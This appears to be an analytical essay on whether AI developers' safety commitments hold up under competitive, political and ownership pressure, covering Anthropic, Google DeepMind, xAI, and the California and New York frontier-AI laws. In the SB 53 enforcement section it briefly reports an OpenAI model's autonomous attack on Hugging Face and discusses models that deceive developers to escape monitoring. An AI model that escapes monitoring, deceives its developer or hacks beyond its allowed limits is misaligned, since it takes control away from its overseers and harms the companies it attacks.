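Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Kaplan added that promises by one company made little sense if its competitors were "blazing ahead", and he denied that the change was a U-turn.

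The second reason was that thresholds had proved hard to define, and later events support this. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". This difficulty is a better reason for flexible tests than for a duty that depends on what rivals do, since a company can pause on the basis of an imperfect test.

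The third reason goes further than Kaplan's remark. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the world might become less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. As an invented example, suppose three developers each add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, for a total of six, and the careful one stops, leaving four. The pause increases the total risk only if it causes the other two to add more than two extra points between them, for example by raising each from two points to more than three. That could happen if the careful company had a strong influence on its rivals or on governments. Otherwise the pause still reduces the risk, though by less than the public might hope.

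Critics have doubted that Anthropic would lose so much influence. Amodei argues that responsible companies improve others through a "race to the top", in which rivals copy safety practices that attract staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes that this works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlights this concession because it weakens the case for staying at the front. Landymore argues that Anthropic could still set an example even though it cannot control its competitors, and that a political climate hostile to regulation can change.

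*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. It warns that the policy still relies on Anthropic's own reporting and that other companies may use the change as an excuse, but says it is better for Anthropic to be honest about the limits of a promise than to make one it would not keep.

The change fails the first section's rough test for a justified revision. Anthropic did not report that its models had become less dangerous. It argued that competition would make a pause more burdensome and less protective, and it acknowledged that the situation it feared, one developer pausing while others continued, had not yet arisen. It therefore removed the duty to pause before that duty had required a sacrifice. The growing burden of the promise explains this better than any change in leadership.

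### The Pentagon's ultimatum and the courts

On the day version 3.0 took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei to discuss a different commitment. Anthropic had a $200 million contract to supply its Claude models to the military, and insisted that nobody use them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to Landymore, Hegseth threatened to end the contract and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless it relaxed these limits. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rules, to force the company to share its technology.

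There is little evidence that Anthropic loosened its policy to please the Pentagon, although the timing looks suspicious. Hegseth's demands concerned what the military could do with Claude, whereas the policy covers when Anthropic trains and releases models, so dropping the pause promise gave him nothing he was reported to have asked for. Anthropic would also have struggled to rewrite the whole policy, consult the trust and get board approval in a few days. The policy change and the demands more plausibly share a cause, because Anthropic listed an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons, and the administration responsible for much of that climate was also making the demands.

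Anthropic refused to give way, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The company challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

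Anthropic thus kept this commitment under much heavier pressure than anyone had publicly put on the pause promise. Competition was an argument against both, since the Pentagon could get models without such limits from other developers. Anthropic's leaders accepted that argument for the pause promise but not for this commitment, which suggests that their own priorities mattered as much as their rivals' behaviour. A successor with different priorities could accept the Pentagon's terms by signing a new contract.

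The appeals court's reasoning could also affect other developers. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A developer needs some of that ability to enforce limits on how customers use a model, so the government may treat a company that keeps it as a less reliable supplier.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders did plan for a time when they might no longer be in charge, or might judge badly. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust with places for five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company, and they choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 for his government post. Anthropic names Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity,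 as chair, and has announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, as a trustee.

The trust's power comes from Class T shares, which only it can hold. These shares let it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number was designed to grow from one to a majority. By April 2026 it had chosen four of the seven directors: Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. All four are experienced business executives, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. The trust also receives advance notice of some actions that could greatly change the company, and since April 2026 the safety policy has entitled it to regular briefings on training, tests and risks.

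Stockholders can change these arrangements. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three routes:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree to the change.
2. The trustees and the directors agree, but only before the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders makes the change without the trustees' consent.

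The third route protects investors against trustees who act badly, but it also means that the trust cannot veto decisions about its own future. The founders made the required supermajority grow over time because they expected a firm commitment to become more necessary as the technology became more powerful.

The board had to consult the trustees about the policy change of February 2026 but could go ahead against their advice. The trust had chosen about half of the directors by then and could have tried to influence the board through them, but directors make their own decisions once elected. Nothing in the public record suggests that the trustees tried to stop the change. The trust gained the right to approve some Risk Reports in February and powers over outside review in April, which left it with more power than before.

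### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion. It has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the trust elects most of the board. New investors therefore cannot take control by buying shares, and in this respect the listing protects the safety policy from outside pressure.

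The policy is less well protected from insiders than from outsiders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many employees own stock, so they would lose money if a decision to protect the public lowered the share price. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in November 2023.

Mowshowitz also finds that the trust will run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. It would then be most powerful after a change of leadership, when a safety commitment most needs defending. But he doubts that it would use that power mainly for safety, because it looks to him like a body for good corporate governance. Trustees who agreed that pausing alone achieves little would have no reason to restore the 2023 promise.

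### The pauses of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced several precautions at once. News reports ran some of them together. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presented the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but the six weeks applied to training. The main steps were:

- **General release.** Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect and block dangerous requests.
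- **Internal use.** It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.
- **Training.** It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if safety progress was too slow.
- **Research.** It would try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the training delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights and improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from model development to safety and security, after moving dozens earlier.

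These steps were probably expensive, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend and may have affected the price. The announcement also did not answer all of the company's critics. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next, several times longer than the wait Anthropic is trying itself.

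No written rule appears to have required any of this. Version 3.4 of the policy, the latest before the announcement, requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. Amodei did not claim that either condition was met, and he justified the training delay partly by how close the competition was, which suggests that Anthropic did not have a clear lead. The accord he signed with Trump in September does not require companies to hold back a model either.

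The release pause comes closest to something the policy required. Under the policy, Anthropic must keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones. Releasing a new model with classifiers below that standard would have broken the policy. But Amodei said the classifiers did not meet the higher standard that he thought more capable models needed. He also called the company's actions "voluntary and unilateral".

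The 2023 policy might well have required a similar pause. Inadequate protection for weights and inadequate defences against misuse were the shortfalls that would have triggered one under version 1.0, if the model had reached the relevant danger level. Amodei and his colleagues were willing to pause nine months after they dropped the requirement to do so. Their willingness also seems to have changed within a few weeks. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but it did so in November.

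### What a successor would inherit

If Amodei left before January, his successor could start the postponed training run and release the paused models without amending the safety policy. The policy would not require a board vote on the change. Under the 2023 policy, a successor who faced the same shortfalls in a level 3 model would have had to put the safeguards in place first, or else persuade the board to change the policy, consult the trust and publish the new version. Having to amend the policy makes a reversal slower and easier to see, but the events of February 2026 show that it does not prevent one if the board agrees.

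To require a successor to be cautious, Anthropic would need to specify when a pause is mandatory, give the decision to someone who does not report to the chief executive, and require outside consent to any amendment. It already does part of this, since the trust elects most directors and must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' conduct. But the trust cannot veto changes to the policy, and the conditions for a mandatory pause rarely apply.

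Amodei wrote that he hopes to formalise the November steps over time. Adding them to the policy would have more effect now than in 2023, because a California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). If the 14-day wait were in the policy, a successor who ignored it could be breaking the law, unless the board had removed it first.

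## Google, DeepMind and xAI when owners rewrite the rules

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation can choose some of the people in charge. DeepMind and xAI each had a controlling owner who could choose all of them, so their safety commitments lasted only while that owner agreed to keep them.

### What Google promised DeepMind in 2014

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for about $600 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in 2010 to build AGI. Neither company published the terms of the sale, so almost everything known about the safeguards in the deal comes from journalists' sources.

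TIME reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google* described another safeguard, a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to one anonymous person familiar with the sale, it put an ethics board in control of any AGI DeepMind built. A second source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

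The accounts of what the board did are hard to reconcile. Hodson's source said in 2019 that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most dangerous technology. But TIME reported that an independent ethics board met only once, and that Google's general AI Principles soon replaced it. In a summary reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), former DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch dates the meeting to 2015 and calls it informal. The contract may have stayed in force while the board did nothing, or the reports may describe two different boards. Without the contract's text, outsiders can't tell whether Google broke it, changed it with DeepMind's consent, or never had to apply it because DeepMind had not built AGI.

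Even a well-written agreement would have been hard for DeepMind to enforce, because Google owned DeepMind after the sale and could replace the people who would have had to approve a lawsuit. Ben & Jerry's avoided this problem with an independent board that chose its own successors and could sue Unilever.

Hassabis had informal leverage. Many researchers were more loyal to him than to Google, Hodson found, and Google didn't want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. But this leverage did not protect everything. In 2016 Suleyman had promised that DeepMind would never link hospital patients' data to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division, giving the partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind replied that the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals agreed, which gave these outside parties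 a veto over their contracts, though DeepMind had none over its own future.

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more independence, and suggested a structure like a nonprofit's, according to The Verge Today. Google refused. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that a board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Fudzilla (2021), citing a Wall Street Journal report. The companies confirmed that the board included Suleyman, who had by then moved to Google, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, Google Brain.

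In remarks that Kirsch quotes, Hassabis has since defended taking the energy that had gone into "the trustless negotiation" and using it to build real trust. A trustless arrangement works even if the parties stop trusting each other. Trust may well have got DeepMind more money and freedom than a legal fight would have. But it depended on particular people and gave DeepMind nothing to enforce if Google's priorities changed.

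### The 2018 pledge and its exceptions

Google made its own promise about weapons under pressure from its employees. In 2017 it began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work in 2018, and several resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and chief executive Sundar Pichai published the company's AI Principles.

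The principles included a list of applications that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

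The list did not rule out military customers, and it left Google to decide what a technology's main purpose was. Pichai said at the time that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. A month later DeepMind, Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean went further and signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world* also mentions such pledges.

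Project Nimbus showed the limits of Google's wording while the principles were still in force. Google and Amazon signed the $1.2 billion contract in 2021 to supply cloud computing to Israel. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred the companies from denying their services to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google had thus made an enforceable promise to a customer that could conflict with its principles, which the public had no way to enforce. The company maintained that the contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

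In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military access to their technology and set up a new body to prevent such access in future. In June Ibrahim told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance. By August Google had met neither of the letter's requests, four people told TIME.

### How Google removed the pledge

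On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list was on a web page, which management could change without a vote by stockholders or consent from employees or anyone else. *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Werdmuller, 2025) quotes a TechCrunch report that the list had been on the page a week earlier. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) established the change by comparing the page with earlier screenshots.

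Google published a blog post the same day by Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. Fortune (2025) reported that the post did not mention the deleted promises. In place of the list, the principles now promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with, among other things, international law and human rights. The Office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to Google that the new language was vague. Google weakened the AI Principles but kept them and never announced that it was withdrawing anything, although the promise about weapons disappeared completely.

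Hassabis and Manyika argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. This is a respectable argument for working with democratic armed forces, but the old principles already allowed that. It does not explain why Google needed to drop a promise that covered only surveillance in breach of international norms. Google also offered no evidence that AI weapons had become less dangerous. By the first section's rough test, the disadvantage to Google of keeping the promise had changed more than the danger had.

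Donald Trump's return to office probably made military work more attractive to Google, and Pichai had attended his inauguration two weeks before the pledge was deleted, but the company had been moving in this direction for years. A change of company leader can't explain the deletion, because Pichai had published the pledge himself and was still running Google when it disappeared. Hassabis, who had negotiated the 2014 promise, co-wrote the post that accompanied the deletion.

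### From a drone challenge to classified networks

Internal review still had some effect after the deletion. In February 2026, after an ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, Tom's Hardware reported.

Two months later Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes language against using them for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Google also agreed to adjust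 its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said it kept full discretion over its own. Google said it supported work such as logistics, cybersecurity and the defence of critical infrastructure.

The 2018 principles might not have prevented this deal. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Google could have argued that injuring people is not its main purpose. Critics inside the company could still have quoted the pledge, and Google would have had to explain how it could keep it without a veto over how the Pentagon used the model. The separate pledge on autonomous weapons also covers support for their use, which makes it harder to reconcile with the contract.

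Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, tried to stop the deal. More than 250 DeepMind employees signed his petition asking Dean to oppose it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes a 25-page proposal with alternative contract terms and ways to oversee them. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, who, by Turner's account, did nothing with it before Google signed. Turner resigned, and criticised Hassabis for claiming that DeepMind's principles had not changed. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal, but this is impossible to verify, and Google had strong commercial reasons to go ahead.

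In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). By then, few written commitments remained for a successor to undo. If the 2014 promise had depended mainly on his influence, Google had already overridden or outlasted that influence while he was still in charge.

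### Why protest worked in 2018 and not later

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Removal of the pledge, 2025 | Pentagon deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff could object | Before the contract came up for renewal | After Google had changed the page | Before signing, because of a leak |
| Visible opposition | About 4,000 signatures, roughly 5% of the workforce | About 300 DeepMind staff sought to join a union that spring | More than 600 signatures, roughly 0.3% of the workforce |
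| Result | Google let the contract lapse and published the pledge | The pledge stayed off the page | Google signed |

In 2018 employees opposed a single contract, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and Google could satisfy them by letting it expire. The 2025 decision involved no contract they could oppose, and it was already public when they learned of it, so they had no deadline to use as leverage. The figure of 300 comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that staff were also unhappy about Google's ties to Israel.

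Employees' bargaining power had also fallen. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that current and former staff blamed layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI. In April 2024 Google had dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins over Nimbus, which made protest look riskier than it had in 2018.

This explanation is less convincing for DeepMind's best researchers, whom rivals were eager to hire. The share of DeepMind staff who signed the 2024 letter was about the same as the share of Google's workforce who had opposed Maven, but the letter achieved much less. One reason may be that quitting had become a weaker threat to the military work, since OpenAI and xAI had made similar agreements with the Pentagon and Anthropic was the only leading laboratory to have refused. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage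 had never been very direct and came from making controversial projects too expensive to continue. This account implies that refusing such an agreement would also have cost Google more than in 2018.

Resignations continued in October 2026, when Kirsch left, as did Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient. Liguori told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to the company's current military contracts, not to speculative future dangers. Google told the BBC that it reviewed such contracts under its AI Principles and had safe channels for staff to raise concerns. Breese reported that Liguori's public criticism helped force Google to back down over gagging former staff.

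DeepMind employees in London are seeking union recognition to gain a legal right to be heard. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind who voted backed the bid. They asked Google to restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. After talks failed, two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that by 1 December employees expected a vote soon.

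A victory would give the unions less power over military work than many supporters may hope. An employer forced by British law to recognise a union normally has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The unions could negotiate over weapons, an ethics body or a right to refuse projects only if Google separately agreed to discuss them. They would still be permanent organisations that Google could not dissolve, and their members could use a pay dispute to press for other demands.

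### xAI's brief time as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that its stated purpose was to have a significant positive effect overall on society and the environment. Anthropic used the Delaware version when it was founded, as did OpenAI in its later restructuring.

xAI had given up its public benefit status by 9 May 2024, about 14 months after the company began. Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status* describes how the company removed the benefit language from its charter. Around the same time, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its mission to benefit humanity.

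xAI made no public announcement. The change appeared only in records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which was retelling a CNBC investigation. CNBC published it in August 2025, more than 15 months after the change, when a legal advocacy group had found the filings. In May 2025 one of Musk's own lawyers was still describing xAI in court papers as a public benefit corporation.

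Nevada requires a board resolution and at least two-thirds of the stockholders' votes to end benefit status. Musk controlled xAI, but the company never announced how anyone voted, so it is unclear whether he could have reached two-thirds alone. If he held 60% of the votes, he would have needed investors with another 7% to agree, and those who had bought shares to make money would have had little reason to refuse. Delaware dropped its own two-thirds requirement in 2020, so an ordinary majority is now enough there unless a company's charter requires more.

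### What the status required and who could enforce it

Benefit status does not require a company to avoid any particular danger. Nevada law already lets directors of ordinary companies consider employees, customers and the community. Benefit status turns that option into a duty, but a director could consider the risk of releasing an unsafe model, decide that the product's benefits outweighed it, and still have met that duty.

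The most specific duty is disclosure. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its social and environmental performance every year and to publish a report. xAI apparently never published one. It gave up the status soon after its first anniversary, which may have freed it from most of this duty.

As in Delaware, the public cannot enforce the duty in Nevada, where that right belongs mainly to the company, its directors and its stockholders. At xAI, Musk could influence who served as a director, and the investors had little to gain from a lawsuit that slowed the company down. Secrecy weakened enforcement further because customers and journalists who wanted to complain did not know the status had ended.

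xAI's benefit corporation status offered the least protection against a controlling owner, who could comply with it with little effort and then remove it. OpenAI's restructuring offered stronger protection because two attorneys general obtained specific conditions and can enforce them in court. xAI had not started as a charity, so no attorney general had a similar claim on its assets.

Benefit status can still be useful in a company whose owners want it. It protects directors who give up some profit for safety, because a stockholder would find it harder to accuse them of neglecting their duty. But Musk needed little protection from other stockholders and had few reasons to keep a status that required annual reports.

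### A safety framework under three owners

xAI merged with Musk's social media company X in March 2025, and the combined company did not restore the benefit status, TipRanks reported. In February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired it. Musk controlled all of these companies, so the mergers changed the legal owner without changing the person in charge.

The draft safety framework that xAI published before the first merger covered only models that xAI was not yet developing. The final version came out late, in August 2025, when xAI was already part of the combined company. Under that version, a model was safe enough to release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and lied in fewer than half the cases on a standard test of honesty. These numerical limits make the framework easier to check than most, but the limit on lying is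 lenient.

The merger with X therefore did not end the framework, and may have had little to do with its delay, since xAI had not finished one before the merger either. The acquisition by SpaceX put xAI under different managers and inside a much larger business. That month a former employee told the Verge that safety at xAI was effectively dead, though this is one insider's account and may reflect a personal grievance. The people who apply a framework can leave after a merger even if the document remains in place, and outsiders will usually notice only a change in the document.

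SpaceX could rewrite the framework without consent from xAI's customers or the Seoul summit's hosts because it had bought the company that made the promise. Musk made a new commitment to outside audits and an independent board committee when he signed the September 2026 accord with Trump. But he controls the company that would choose the auditors and directors, so within the company the accord depends on his consent, as the benefit status did.

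## Safety statutes under political pressure in California, New York and the European Union

Elon Musk could remove xAI's benefit status because he controlled the company, but he cannot repeal a state law that applies to it. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the safety of frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Politicians soon tried to override or soften several of these laws, and some succeeded.

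### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules binding

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The state Senate had given it final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). A year earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener.

The text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold, so part of what Trump revoked in Washington came back in Sacramento. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Since January 2026 these companies have had to:

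- publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company
- comply with that framework
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, or earlier
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
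- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Smaller developers of frontier models have to report incidents too.

The largest change is that the law now requires companies to follow their own frameworks. Before 2026 the frameworks were promises, and usually nobody could take a company to court for breaking them. The legislature said it acted because the major developers had made such frameworks standard practice, but some did not report consistently or fully enough.

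SB 53 lists the subjects that a company's safety framework must cover but sets almost no standards for them. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, but the company chooses the method. The law does not require a pause. A promise only to consider a pause is hard to break, so SB 53 gives cautious lawyers another reason to keep frameworks vague.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Only the attorney general can sue for them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. In the pause example from the first section, the successor abandoned any pause that cost more than $70 million. One maximum fine would raise that limit to $71 million. Companies probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit and the documents they would have to disclose than about the fine.

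### What a company can still change

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and may rewrite it at any time. After a material change, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

A company therefore breaks the law if it skips a promised test and then deletes the promise, but not if it deletes the promise first. It might even be able to weaken its framework, release a model the next day and publish the new terms weeks later, though the attorney general could argue that the version on its website still bound it.

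Even so, large developers now have to explain their changes, which makes it easier to tell a weakened framework from an improved one. They also cannot make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how well they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

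A company can also choose which promises to put in its legally binding document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and said that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* would remain voluntary. If it adds the 14-day wait of November 2026 only to the voluntary policy, a later chief executive who ignores the wait will probably not breach the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, so the company could not keep claiming to observe the wait.

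A less obvious gap, near the end of SB 53, is that the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency could exempt a supplier from part of the law by writing a conflicting term into a contract, without needing Congress or a court to act. No agency appears to have tried this. But the Pentagon has already negotiated terms with Google over safety settings, and a government that disliked SB 53 could find the clause useful.

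### Employees who report dangers

SB 53 gives some employees a way to act when managers abandon a policy. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports, so the law would bar exit agreements like those OpenAI used until 2024 if they covered these reports. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers, except those a report accuses.

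These employees can sue the company themselves. An employee must show that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees.

The whistleblower protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which leaves out most engineers and all outside contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow definition to late amendments, which also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An older Californian law still protects any employee who tells the authorities about a violation of law, which now includes breaking a published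 framework. But engineers outside the safety teams remain unprotected when they report dangers that violate no rule, such as an unforeseen threat that the framework does not cover.

### The first year of enforcement

The first public accusation came in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it thought this one could not. The two sides disagreed about the meaning of a sentence in the framework, which OpenAI had written and was able to change.

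*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face that summer, and Wiener considered this gap a mistake. Under the law's reporting rules, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed. An autonomous cyberattack qualifies only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without causing injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore break into several companies without causing a critical safety incident as the law defines it.

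Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, nevertheless opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

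Such a case could rely on California's older law on unfair business practices instead of SB 53. The older law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each misled customer separately, 400 customers would be enough to reach $1 million, the maximum for one breach of SB 53. SB 53 may help mainly by giving the state written promises and published reports to compare with the company's conduct.

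Bonta had also been hiring for this work. In February he said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Without such staff, a statute would have produced documents that few officials had time to check.

### New York's law changed before it started

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar aim, but Governor Kathy Hochul had objections when she signed it in December 2025. In a memorandum, she wrote that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" and recorded a deal with legislators to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January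 2027.

The amendments brought the RAISE Act much closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Polk (2026), large developers will have to publish a framework, follow it, and file disclosures with the state.

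| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Reporting an incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can add detail | Mostly the legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The new office may prove the most important difference. It can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could therefore ask for more detail in a framework without a new law, but a later governor could also appoint people who ask for less.

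Hochul weakened the penalties by bargaining over her signature, before any company had to comply. A governor who can veto a whole bill is in a strong position to rewrite it after it passes, yet supporters often treat the legislature's vote as the hard part.

### What a president can do to a state law

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He described state AI laws as a patchwork that slowed American companies down, and he set several officials to work against them. The text in the Federal Register gave these instructions:

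1. The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
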